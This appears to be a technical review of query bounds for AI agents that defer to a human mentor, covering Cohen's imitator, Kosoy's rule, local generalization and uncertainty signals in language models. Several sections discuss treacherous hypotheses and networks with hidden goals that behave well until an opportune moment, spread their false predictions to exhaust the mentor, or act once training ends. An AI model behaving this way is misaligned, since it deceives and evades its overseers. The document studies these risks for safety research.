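The theorem is uninformative for a run of this length. The measured number of queries is about 26 times log2 N and less than a thousandth of N, so this agent behaves much more like one whose queries grow with log N than one whose queries grow in proportion to N.

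A rough calculation explains the 487. Suppose the mentor says yes to some question two times in three. Every yes doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 over 1/3, and every no halves them, so each answer adds a third of a doubling on average. With α at 10^−14, the agent keeps considering the wrong value until the odds reach about 10^14 to one, which is 47 doublings, or about 140 answers. Each query answers all four questions for a client, so three clients need about 420 queries, plus some extra because the agent has to wait for the slowest of each client's four questions. By the same calculation, an α a thousand times smaller would add only about 90 queries, although it would multiply the limit in Theorem 1 by a billion.

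But the toy hypotheses are easy to tell apart, because any wrong one gives noticeably different probabilities for at least one client, and every client calls often. The worst cases come from hypotheses that agree with the truth almost all the time.

### Christiano's worst case

Christiano described such a list in the 2021 discussion. There are N equally likely hypotheses about a mentor who never acts at random, and N decisions to make. At every decision, N − 1 hypotheses predict the same action and one predicts a different action. At nearly every decision, the odd one out is a bad hypothesis, and the others predict the right action. At one decision, which the agent cannot identify beforehand, the odd one out is the true hypothesis, and all the others predict the same catastrophic action.

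The agent can't ignore a single hypothesis that disagrees with the rest, so it may have to ask N times, which equals 1/w. This is the same problem as the court-order archive, with hypotheses that differ from the truth at only one or two moments. Cohen pointed out that the case is not perfectly symmetrical, because queries remove some bad hypotheses. But he accepted the conclusion and noted that the bound he had proved was worse.

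Christiano also guessed that w is probably below 2^(−10^14) for a real person. A program that correctly describes how a human decides would then be more than 10^14 bits long, and 1/w would have about 30 trillion digits. Even the logarithm of 1/w is too large for the running example, because at one bit per answer, 10^14 queries would occupy the mentor for nearly two billion years. Nearly all of those bits would have to come from other sources, such as records of what people have already written and done.

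Cohen called the worst case "preposterous" as a description of the real world. If the agent's first observation were a paragraph of text, he would expect at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth to have predicted a different paragraph. While observations keep ruling out such large shares, the number of queries needed grows only with log(1/w), and he was not convinced that this phase ever ends. If it does end, the remaining hypotheses are ones that could predict the mentor correctly but deliberately err, each at a different time. The number of remaining queries would then be at most proportional to the weight of those hypotheses divided by the weight of the truth.

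Christiano agreed that the count would be logarithmic for a while, but objected that a safety guarantee would then depend mainly on this informal, unproved step. Cohen conceded that the step might be hard to formalize except as an extra assumption.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) gives a condition for the logarithmic phase in a related problem, where a learner picks inputs and asks a person what a program should output for them. If every answer carries at least γ bits of information, the learner stops after at most (1/γ) × log2(1/(2w)) + 1 queries. An answer carries at least one bit if no reply had a probability above one half. If the prior weight of the truth, w, is one in a million, the limit is 19 queries at one bit per answer and 190 at a tenth of a bit. In Christiano's case with a million hypotheses, the expected reply starts with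 a probability of 99.9999%, so an answer is guaranteed to carry only about 1.4 millionths of a bit. The limit is then 13 million queries, more than it would take to remove the hypotheses one by one.

Their learner also stops as soon as one candidate behaviour has more than half the weight. It can therefore settle on a wrong candidate that started with more weight than the truth and fits every answer so far. That may be acceptable for reformatting a spreadsheet, but a deferring agent has to guard against such candidates.

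### Kosoy's rule

A list of all programs includes some that contain a planning system with goals of its own, and these hypotheses can be wrong on purpose. Such a program could keep its weight by predicting the mentor perfectly for years, then make one false prediction when an agent acting on it would advance those goals. Participants in the discussion call such hypotheses malign or treacherous.

Vanessa Kosoy, who had earlier designed a similar deferring agent for reinforcement learning, proposed in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* to treat harmful hypotheses separately from ordinary wrong ones. Her rule needs a lower bound δ on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and an upper bound ε on the combined prior weight of all the harmful ones. The agent starts by discarding every hypothesis that weighs less than δ.

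With two possible actions, the agent adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses favoring each action. It acts if all the hypotheses agree, or if one action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε. Otherwise, it asks a human. Acting on a lead of more than ε is meant to be safe because the harmful hypotheses together have too little weight to create it, so an agent with only the harmless hypotheses would choose the same action.

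Kosoy sketched a proof that the number of queries is O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ). With the constants filled in, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let u be the total prior weight of the hypotheses that no answer has contradicted. It starts at 1 or less.
2. The agent asks only when the two sides differ by at most ε, so neither side weighs more than (u + ε)/2. The answer removes one side completely, and at most (u + ε)/2 is left.
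3. Each query therefore at least halves the amount by which u exceeds ε. After log2(1/δ) queries, the excess is less than δ.
4. The agent never asks when all the survivors agree, so every later query removes at least one hypothesis, which weighs at least δ. The total left is less than ε + δ, and the truth, which also weighs at least δ, always survives. That leaves room for fewer than ε/δ more queries.

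The total number of queries is less than log2(1/δ) + ε/δ. The first term adds few queries for any plausible δ in a small problem, so whether people can answer them all depends on the ratio ε/δ. With δ = 2^−50 and ε = 2^−40, the ratio is 2^10 = 1,024, and the agent makes about 1,070 queries. Answering them takes 36 hours, or 2% of the budget.

| ε/δ | Queries, at most | Mentor's time | Queries if the count grows as the square of the ratio |
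|---|---|---|---|
| 2^5 | about 80 | under 3 hours | about 1,000 |
| 2^10 | about 1,070 | 36 hours | about 1 million |
| 2^15 | about 33,000 | 1,100 hours | about 1 billion |
| 2^100 | about 10^30 | about 2 × 10^25 years | about 10^60 |

The last column is for a mentor who acts with some randomness. Christiano agreed that Kosoy's argument is enough for mentors who act without randomness. For random mentors, he expected a count on the order of (ε/δ)², because a harmful hypothesis could then do its damage through small shifts in probability. He gave no proof, but halving the size of a shift does roughly quadruple the number of answers needed to detect it. If ε/δ is 2^10, the count is about a million, which would take the mentor 19 years to answer.

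Kosoy thought that extending the rule to random mentors and more than two actions would be mostly technical. Cohen was more cautious, because query probabilities can tend to zero and still add up to infinity, which cannot happen when each one is exactly 0 or 1.

### What the rule takes for granted

The designers have to know δ and ε, or at least have safe estimates of them. Kosoy admitted that finding them would not be easy, but expected any scheme for safe AI to have parameters like these.

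The rule also assumes that an agent is safe whenever it predicts with only harmless hypotheses. This is a strong assumption, because the rule lets the agent act when the truth is in the minority. The agent is then wrong, and doesn't find out because it didn't ask. As in the halving algorithm, making fewer queries means making some mistakes, and Kosoy's bound requires all of those mistakes to be tolerable. They aren't tolerable in the court-order archive, where following the majority destroys the one file that matters even though no hypothesis has any goals. Kosoy wanted a formal justification for the assumption, and noted elsewhere in the discussion that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each came from a harmless hypothesis.

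Finally, asking must never be more dangerous than acting. Kosoy assumed this but said that people should question it. Christiano questioned it, worrying about a correlated failure in which many well-behaved systems all stop to wait for a human at the same moment.

The rule also doesn't help in Christiano's worst case, where the harmful hypotheses hold almost all the prior weight. There ε/δ is about N, so the agent may still ask N times. The rule saves queries only when the harmful hypotheses make up a small part of the prior and the true hypothesis doesn't have much less weight than they do.

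### How much harmful hypotheses weigh

If each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight, ε/δ is at least 2^k when some harmful program is k bits shorter than the correct one. The mentor's 54,000 queries a year are enough for a ratio of about 2^15.7, so the correct program can be just under 16 bits longer than the shortest harmful one, or two characters of ordinary text. If the number of queries grows with the square of the ratio, as Christiano suggests, the limit is just under 8 bits.

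Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. He saw no reason to expect the lengths of the shortest correct program and the shortest harmful one to be within a hundred bits of each other, which is one part in ten billion if the agent's models are a trillion bits long. The number of harmful programs also matters. Cohen observed that a single harmful program takes only one query to expose, even if it has many times the weight of the correct one. Christiano replied that if one harmful program is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, about 2^100 others must also be shorter, since adding meaningless bits to it makes new ones.

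Cohen's best guess was that harmful programs are longer than correct ones, because a harmful program has to work out what the mentor would do and also decide when to depart from it. Removing the second part should leave a shorter, correct program. Christiano answered that part of a program is not always shorter than the whole. A short program can generate a long one and run it, so a simulation of a person can be longer than a program that computes the simulation and does other things as well. He added that if Cohen were right, the agent could follow the shortest program that fits and would need no further protection. Cohen agreed that he mainly expected this and said he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

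Kosoy hoped to keep the ratio small by designing a better prior. She worried that a harmful hypothesis could gain an advantage by explaining why the agent is in a situation suitable for an attack. Her sketch gives every hypothesis a large allowance for this explanation, so a shorter one gets no extra weight. Christiano feared that any prior people write down would leave some gap for an attacker to exploit. Kosoy thought most flaws in a prior would affect ε and δ about equally.

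No one in the exchange offered a way to measure ε/δ. A difference of 16 bits in a trillion determines whether the scheme is practical, and general arguments about which kind of program is simpler are much too coarse to establish a difference that small. Christiano also pointed out that the ratio affects how much computation the agent needs. Efficient learning systems probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so an agent that has to consult ε/δ of them needs ε/δ times as much computation.

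### Whether the errors would be spread out

The term ε/δ reflects the worst case for timing, in which each query exposes only one harmful hypothesis. If a thousand harmful hypotheses made their false predictions at the same decision, one query would remove them all.

Cohen expected much of this clustering. Some moments are far better than others for doing harm, so many harmful hypotheses should converge on the same ones. Spreading out would use up the mentor's time and help later hypotheses, but each hypothesis that went early would be exposed and gain nothing. He compared spreading out to a public good that nobody has a reason to provide.

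Christiano replied that a decision stops being a good opportunity when too many harmful hypotheses target it. If the agent is almost certain to ask at the most valuable decision, a planner does better at a less valuable decision where the agent might not ask. In his example, people will answer a billion queries and there are two billion competent harmful hypotheses. The agent must then have at most a one-half probability of asking at some of the two billion best opportunities. A competent hypothesis should therefore do at least half the damage available at the two-billionth-best opportunity.

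According to Cohen, this gets the order of events wrong. The agent asks whenever a hypothesis in the top set dissents, rather than saving its queries for valuable moments, so with a small enough α, a false prediction triggers a query whenever it comes. A harmful hypothesis could succeed only if the operators grew tired of answering and raised α. Other participants suggested that harmful hypotheses might cooperate, or might share enough goals to make sacrifices for one another. Cohen thought both unlikely, because the hypotheses cannot interact, and those that didn't cooperate would benefit as much as those that did.

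Cohen's reply is convincing about safety, since the agent asks at the dangerous moment if the truth is in the top set and α stays fixed, but it does less to limit the workload. Christiano's billion is a limit on how many queries people will tolerate, and an agent that always asks when it should can still exceed it. Cohen was considering the long-run share of decisions that need a query, so he counted a long enough delay between attempts as a success. For a mentor who can give 54,000 answers a year, the timing of the queries matters as much as the total, and the discussion ended without an estimate of either. Until someone finds a reason to expect clustering and can quantify it, ε/δ is the figure to plan with.

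### Later results

No one appears to have tightened Theorem 1. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) put the same imitator to a new use, restraining an agent that pursues rewards. They repeat the finite sum of cubes as an encouraging result without improving it. They acknowledge that a continuing need for human oversight "may be a significant drawback", and they leave open how to approximate the imitator with a realistic amount of computing.

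*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a different kind of agent, a reward-seeking one that has learned to expect high rewards but still believes that a huge loss is possible. It hands control to a mentor when its expected reward falls below a threshold, and also at random moments so that it can learn from what the mentor does. The bound on how far the agent falls short of its best mentor contains ln(1/w) where Theorem 1 has, in effect, 1/w⁴. This agent plans with the weighted average of all its hypotheses, and such averages usually have logarithmic error bounds.

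The improvement does not apply to the imitator, because the new agent relies on a reward signal and doesn't try to match the mentor's probabilities. It also doesn't solve the workload problem. The number of handovers made for safety stays below a bound that doesn't grow with T, but those made for learning follow a fixed schedule and add up to on the order of T^(2/3) × log T steps. Under the schedule in the proof, an agent that looks about ten steps ahead could hand the mentor up to about 310,000 of its first million decisions, nearly six times what one person can answer in a year.

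## Bounding the queries when no situation repeats

Counting hypotheses, or weighing them with a prior, soon becomes impractical when the mentor is a real person, but an agent can compare situations instead. No two X-rays are identical, but a new one may closely resemble one that a doctor has already judged. The agent acts if the current situation is close enough to one the mentor has already judged, and otherwise asks the mentor. This requires a way to measure the distance between situations, but no prior over mentors.

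The number of queries depends mostly on n, the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. The mentor in the running example may be able to keep up with the queries if n is 1, but she cannot if n is 10.

### Local generalization

The assumption behind this approach is called local generalization. It holds if the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* treats each situation as a point with n coordinates and writes μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x. If m(x) is the mentor's action in x, then for any two situations x and x′:

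|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

The constant L measures how quickly the mentor's answer loses its value with distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across. If size is the only measurement and L is 0.01 per millimetre, an agent that applies a doctor's decision about the smaller spot to the larger one adds at most one in a thousand to the risk of a catastrophe.

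In response to the objection that the risk of cancer might jump at exactly 3 mm, Plaut and colleagues argue that the two spots would then not really be similar, and that a better description would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, or L, as long as it can find out the distance to the nearest relevant case.

The difficulty then becomes how to measure distance. In the court-order archive, an agent that compared files by number would find that the archivist had deleted the files on either side of the protected one, so it would delete the protected file too. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

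Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe* proves that this is impossible even when the mentor follows a fairly simple rule.

### Why similarity is not enough

Local generalization doesn't guarantee safety if the mentor's policy, her rule for choosing an action in every situation, can be anything. Theorem 4.1 of *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* shows that if an agent makes a sublinear number of queries, its worst-case chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 as the number of decisions grows, although the mentor runs no risk. This is true even if one number describes each situation, the situations arrive at random, and the agent knows L and the whole sequence in advance.

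The proof builds a difficult environment as follows:

1. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into equal sections.
2. In each section, make one of two actions perfectly safe. The choice in one section is unrelated to the choice in the next.
3. Make the other action safe at the edges of the section and riskiest in the middle, where the risk is L/2 times the section's width. Local generalization allows no more than this.

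Both actions are safe at the edges of each section, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking the assumption. The agent therefore learns nothing about other sections from an answer about one. Narrower sections make each mistake less harmful, but they give the agent more sections to ask about. The proof uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of queries and more slowly than the number of decisions. The agent then has to guess in most sections, and the small risks add up.

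In the running example, with L = 1 and 108,000 sections, the mentor's 54,000 answers cover half the sections. The agent guesses on the other 500,000 decisions and gets about 250,000 wrong, each with an average risk of catastrophe of one in 432,000. Its chance of causing a catastrophe during the year is about 44%. If it makes only 10,000 queries and there are 20,000 sections, the chance is 96%.

No real archivist decides by 108,000 unrelated coin tosses. The theorem shows that the designers have to rule out such mentors explicitly.

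### An algorithm for learnable mentors

The VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension both measure how complicated a set of possible policies is. The VC dimension appeared earlier in the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner if the learner sees the right answer after every decision.

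The VC and Littlestone dimensions can differ greatly. For the archivist with the cutoff date, the VC dimension is one. If the cutoff can be any point on a continuous line, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always pick the midpoint of the range still in doubt. Réveillard and colleagues use this sequence of midpoints to prove their one-dimensional worst case, in which the agent has to ask or guess blindly at every step. But after 20 cases, the range is about a millionth of its original width. Under local generalization, a wrong guess about a case that close to earlier ones does almost no harm.

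The algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe* works if the Littlestone dimension is finite. It also works if the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. Before starting, the agent makes a finite list of policies that approximates everything the mentor might do, and gives each policy the same weight. With two possible actions, it then handles each decision like this:

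1. With a fixed probability p, it asks the mentor, follows her answer and lowers the weight of every policy that predicted something else.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and notes the action that this policy recommends.
3. It searches its memory for the nearest situation in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If that situation is within a set distance, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor, follows her answer and adds it to the memory.

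The random queries in step 1 limit how often the agent picks the wrong action, and the distance check limits how much harm a wrong action can do. As the number of decisions T grows, the designers set a shorter distance, and the total extra risk over the run tends to zero.

Theorem 5.2 limits the expected number of queries to the order of

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + D^n)

Here d is the VC or Littlestone dimension, and D is the largest distance between any two situations that occur. The number σ is 1 if situations are spread evenly and smaller if they are more concentrated. In the Littlestone case, σ does not appear.

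### What the exponent means for the mentor

Setting every factor except the power of T to one gives a rough illustration. For a million decisions, the formula gives 100,000 queries when n = 1 and about 720,000 when n = 10. The mentor can answer 54,000. When n = 1, the query rate falls to 1% only once T reaches 10^12, which would take the running example's agent a million years. When n = 10, T must reach 10^84.

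The true factors could make the figures much worse. For ten dimensions, D^n is 1,024 if D is 2 instead of 1, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14.

The exponent is so close to one because an agent needs a huge number of examples to have one near every point in a space with many dimensions. Ten evenly spaced examples put every point on a line of length one within a twentieth of an example. A grid with the same spacing needs 100 examples for a square and ten billion for a ten-dimensional cube, and the corners of each cell are still more than a twentieth from the nearest example.

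The safety guarantee also weakens as the number of dimensions, n, grows. With the other factors set to one, the bound on the extra risk of catastrophe is T^(−1/(2n+1)). When T is one million, this bound is 1% for one dimension and 52% for ten. In the ten-dimensional case, a mentor could answer 720,000 questions without gaining any useful assurance of safety.

Most of the 100,000 queries come from step 1, in which the agent asks at random however familiar the situation is. The recommended p is T^(−1/(4n+2)), or one in ten for a million decisions in one dimension. An agent with these settings would make about 100,000 random queries a year in any environment, even when doing ordinary work. Queries about unfamiliar situations contribute only about 10,000 to the illustration.

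### An agent that also has to earn reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe by being useless, so the 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues adds a requirement to do the job. The agent's actions now affect which situations it meets next, nothing ever restarts, and its total reward has to come close to the mentor's. The proof has three steps, each of which turns a solution of an easier problem into a solution of a harder one:

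1. Start with any learner that sees the right answer after every decision. Make it ask at random k times in T decisions and learn only from those answers. Its limit on mistakes grows by a factor of roughly T/k.
2. Add the distance check, so that each remaining mistake does little harm. The agent now avoids catastrophe.
3. Use the same agent, unchanged, where it has to earn reward. If its total extra risk is at most R under every way of assigning risks that satisfies local generalization, its reward over T steps falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1) × R, with a maximum reward of one per step.

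Avoiding disaster is not the same as doing well, but the last step works because the guarantee covers every such assignment of risks, including one in which the "catastrophe" is ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. An agent that avoids such places stays close to the mentor's path and earns nearly what she would.

The method is also more general than the earlier one, because it accepts any suitable learner in step 1. The limit on queries improves to the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again multiplied by factors for the complexity of the policy and the spread of situations. With those factors at one, the two papers compare as follows:

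| Dimensions, n | Queries in a million decisions, 2024 bound | Queries in a million decisions, 2025 bound | Decisions before the rate is 1%, 2024 bound | Decisions before the rate is 1%, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 10^12 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 | 10^20 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 | 10^84 | 10^44 |
| 784 | 996,000 | 991,000 | 10^6276 | 10^3140 |

The newer bound allows twice as many dimensions for the same exponent, but only the one-dimensional agent asks few enough queries for the mentor to answer. In the last row, each situation is described by 784 measurements, such as the brightness of every pixel in a 28-by-28 image, and the agent asks about almost every situation.

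Designers don't have to use the settings behind this table. The general form of the second step lets them choose both the number of random queries, k, and the distance threshold, ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T/k mistakes, each of which adds at most ε to the risk if L is 1, and it needs about 1/ε^n further queries to cover the space. If they allow k queries for each purpose, keeping the total extra risk below r takes

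k = (T/r)^(n/(n+1))

For a million decisions and an extra risk of 1%, k is 10,000 in one dimension (one measurement per situation), 215,000 in two and a million in three. Better settings therefore help a lot in one dimension, where random and unfamiliar queries total about 20,000. In three dimensions, the agent may already have to ask about every decision.

Plaut and colleagues describe their limits as "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because of the computation it requires. With a Littlestone dimension of 10 and a million decisions, the earlier algorithm's list of policies could have about 2 × 10^54 entries. Neither paper reports an experiment.

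They suggest that supplying a set of recorded decisions at the start could greatly reduce the number of queries, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. Their agent currently knows nothing about the mentor's choices until it asks.

### When there are finitely many situations

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) avoids the dependence on dimension by assuming finitely many situations, actions and hypotheses. Each of the N hypotheses describes both how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. She also assumes that the mentor never enters a trap (a situation that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve) and always has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action.

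These assumptions let the agent treat any action the mentor might take as safe. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action only if every hypothesis still on its list gives the mentor some chance of taking that action. Otherwise, it hands the decision to the mentor. It also drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

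The bound on the number of queries grows as the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. Planning 10,000 times further ahead multiplies the bound by only ten. The bound also grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. If the other factors equal one, the bound for ten hypotheses and a horizon of a million steps is about 1,000 queries.

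Even that figure has only a weak guarantee. Kosoy bounds the probability that the agent exceeds a given number of queries, but part of her bound becomes small only when the horizon is much longer than N^6 steps, where N is the number of hypotheses. N^6 is a million for ten hypotheses and 10^12 for a hundred.

Plaut and colleagues object that an agent with enough time could ask about every situation if there were only finitely many, and that real situations never repeat exactly. But Kosoy's agent can eventually perform almost as well as possible even if its mentor seldom chooses the best action, whereas theirs is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor.

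### When the mentor has clear preferences

Neither of these approaches accounts for how easy the mentor's decisions are. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a mentor who acts partly at random and shows that the number of queries depends on how clear her preferences are. In selective sampling, cases arrive one at a time and the learner decides which ones to ask about.

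Their measure of clarity is the margin, the difference between the probabilities of the mentor's most likely action and the next most likely. An archivist who keeps a certain kind of contract 70% of the time and deletes it 30% of the time has a margin of 0.4. The agent works as follows:

1. It fits a model of the mentor's probabilities to her answers so far.
2. It finds how far any other model that still agrees well enough with those answers could differ from the fitted one on the current case.
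3. If the difference could change which action she favours, it asks. Otherwise, it takes her favourite action.

This adapts the KWIK principle to a mentor who is not fully consistent. If one of the models is correct, then with high probability the agent picks the mentor's favourite action every time it acts alone.

For any margin ε, the number of queries is at most of the order of

(number of decisions with a margin of ε or less) + R × E/ε²

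R limits the total prediction error of the method that fits the model. E, the eluder dimension, is the length of the longest sequence of cases in which each case can still be a surprise, meaning that some model nearly matches the truth on the earlier cases but differs from it on that one. For N hypotheses, E can be as large as N − 1, the same as the worst case for removing hypotheses one at a time. For a model that adds up d weighted features, R is about d × log T and E is about d.

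With ten features, a million decisions and constants set to one, the last term is about 1,400/ε². If the archivist's margin is always above 0.2, the agent makes about 35,000 queries, which fits the budget. If the margin is only known to be above 0.1, the number rises to 138,000, which exceeds the budget. If 3% of decisions have margins of 0.2 or less, they can add 30,000 queries to the 35,000, and the total of 65,000 is also too many.

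So the mentor may spend much of her time on cases where she is nearly undecided. On an exact tie the agent never stops asking, because no amount of data can show which action she favours. If either action would be acceptable, her answers are of little use. A designer could let the agent act on close calls, but only after checking that the mentor hesitates because the choice is unimportant rather than hard.

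Random order helps here as it did with the cutoff date. Sekhari and colleagues replace the eluder dimension with a version of the disagreement coefficient, which is never larger. If the margins are spread evenly between zero and one, the number of queries then grows as T^(2/3). The number of features affects the multiplier but not the exponent, whereas under local generalization each extra dimension moves the exponent closer to one. This improvement requires a stronger assumption, that one of the agent's models gives the mentor's probabilities correctly.

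Their results also suggest that recordings can be a poor substitute for queries. They construct a problem with H steps in which a learner needs on the order of 2^H recorded attempts by an inconsistent expert to perform well, or about a trillion recordings for 40 steps. An agent that can ask about the situations it reaches avoids this exponential growth.

### Ordinary cases

The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues make two kinds of query. The designers fix the number of random queries in advance, so easy cases don't reduce it. The number of queries about unfamiliar situations depends on which situations the agent meets in practice.

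Suppose an office receives a million forms a year. Each form is described by ten measurements, but there are only 500 standard types, forms of the same type differ by less than the distance threshold, and the mentor treats them alike. The agent then needs at most 500 queries to become familiar with every type, plus one each time its chosen policy recommends something the mentor has not done with that type. Almost all of the ten-dimensional space contains no forms, so the agent never has to cover it. If the policies soon learn to predict the mentor well, answering queries about unfamiliar forms may take her less than a week.

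The theorem allows for situations scattered throughout the space because it has to hold for every environment. Before relying on a smaller number of queries, designers would need to know how their own situations cluster and how often a new type appears. They could estimate both from past records by counting the cases that lie farther than the threshold from every earlier case.

The only experiment in this group of papers is small but encouraging. Sekhari and colleagues tested a practical version of their agent on Cart Pole, a standard simulation in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole and four numbers describe each situation. They compared it with DAgger, an imitation method that asks the expert at every step. Their agent took longer to reach the maximum score but made far fewer queries. With a single expert, it also learned more per query than a version that asked at every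 step and always received the expert's best action.

With n = 4 and the other factors set to one, the 2025 bound of Plaut and colleagues would allow about 250,000 queries in a million decisions, so the experiment gives some reason to expect fewer in practice. But the practical version used a small neural network to approximate the range of plausible models, and it mostly performed poorly when one setting of that approximation was too low. Cart Pole also restarts whenever the pole falls, so an agent that wrongly chose not to ask lost only that attempt.

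## Estimating the queries of a trained system and the hours they take

The Cart Pole agent had to approximate its range of plausible models because a trained neural network does not come with one. Training gradually adjusts a set of random numbers until the network's outputs fit the data. It produces a single set, with no record of which other sets would have fitted as well or how probable each one was. The query bounds therefore don't apply to trained networks, because nobody can look up the prior weight of the truth or check whether the surviving hypotheses agree.

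Designers need another sign that the network may be wrong. They can then estimate the workload from how often that sign appears and how long people take to answer each query.

### One model instead of a list

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He first objected that Cohen's proof treats the trained network as an ideal statistician. He withdrew that objection when he saw that the proof describes the training process, but he still doubted that real training works that way. Weighing many candidates takes a lot of computation, so developers improve one candidate step by step, and Hubinger expected them to prefer the method that needs less computation however much computing power they had. He thought this method produces roughly the single most probable hypothesis, and that it is hard to get from there to the several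 leading hypotheses a deferring agent has to compare.

Kosoy replied that any learning method that works well must approximate the ideal in some sense, and she suggested substitutes for the list. Developers could train several networks from different random starting points, or evolve a population of them, and check how well they agree. They could also train a network to give the opposite answer and see how much harder that is. If training a network to output "delete" is nearly as easy as training one to output "keep", the data don't determine which answer is right. A third option is the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of very wide networks that gives a margin of error for each prediction. Kosoy acknowledged that none of these methods would have a formal guarantee.

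Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, probably more so as they get larger. This similarity greatly affects the number of queries. Suppose an agent consults five networks on a million decisions a year, each with two possible actions, and each network is wrong on 5% of them. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together about once every three years. But they disagree on about 226,000 decisions a year, more than four times what the mentor in the running example can answer. If the five networks make exactly the same errors, they never disagree, so the agent makes 50,000 mistakes a year and never queries the mentor.

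Five networks also need five times the computation of one. This is a much smaller increase than Christiano estimated for consulting every relevant hypothesis, which would multiply the computation by ε/δ. That factor is about a thousand even in the favourable case where Kosoy's rule takes 36 hours of the mentor's time. Kosoy hoped that an efficient algorithm could consider the plausible hypotheses without running all of them, and Christiano asked whether anyone knew how to write one.

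Kosoy also proposed training a network to abstain. It would practise in artificial environments, where good predictions would raise its score, bad ones would lower it, and asking would leave it unchanged. Testing the network in n such environments, each for as long as its eventual deployment, would reduce the chance of failure in deployment to roughly 1/n. Getting that chance down to 1% for a one-year deployment would take a hundred simulated years. Hubinger objected that a network with hidden goals could behave well until it recognized that training was over. Kosoy thought that purely artificial data would give the network nothing to recognize this by. Hubinger doubted that a system trained without real data could compete.

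### Signals that can trigger a query

Agents can use several signals to decide when to ask for help. One is disagreement in an ensemble, a group of networks that handle the same decision. Another is an error prediction from a second model, trained on past cases where the first one went wrong or a person stepped in. A third is distance from the training data. ThriftyDAgger, a method from robotics research, combines the last two and, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) explains, bases its requests for help on novelty and risk.

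*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys additional signals of uncertainty that language models provide: a model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to each word, its internal activity, and how much its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. Repeated sampling can substitute for an ensemble and takes less compute, but it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently because all the answers come from one network.

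The other signals have gaps too. A learned predictor may miss a kind of error that was absent from its training examples. Using distance from the training data as a signal leads to queries about new but harmless cases, and it misses a file that looks ordinary but is under a court order.

A signal also needs a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that the cheapest policy is to ask whenever the probability of being right is below

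1 − (cost of a query) / (cost of a mistake)

If a mistake is four times as bad as a query, the agent should ask when it is less than 75% confident, and if a mistake is a thousand times as bad, the threshold rises to 99.9%. This rule assumes that the agent's confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, it is right on 80% of the decisions in which it has 80% confidence. Calibration is hardest when the stakes are high, because the agent then has to distinguish a 99% chance of being right from a 99.9% chance.

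*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a small language model that can pass a task to a stronger one. The small model updates its estimated probability of success as it works, and hands over the task when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The proven limit on its losses depends on calibration, and the method failed in simulation when calibration was poor. Whether the word-level probabilities of current models are calibrated well enough still needs to be tested.

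### How well language-model agents know when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers called a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. To separate a model's caution from its ability to judge its own accuracy, the researchers first told it how accurate a simple rule was for cases like the current one.

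The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, its threshold, varied widely between models. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B, the fitted threshold was over 100%, so the model mostly escalated even when the rule was almost always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. If every decision in the running example had an 80% chance of being right and the agent applied its threshold strictly, an agent built on GPT-5-mini would never ask, and one built on GPT-5-nano would ask a million times a year.

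Without the accuracy information, the models' escalation rates implied average accuracies between 76% and 97%, while their actual averages were between 75% and 80%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was close to its actual accuracy overall (80% against 78%), but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. An agent with this pattern would ask the mentor needless questions about loans and make mistakes on toxic comments without reporting them.

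Training helped the models use confidence more than it helped them assess it. After the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write out the cost calculation, it followed the rule almost perfectly when given the accuracy figure, even on a type of task it had not practised. Without that figure, the model made up its own, and its score fell from 100% to about 84%.

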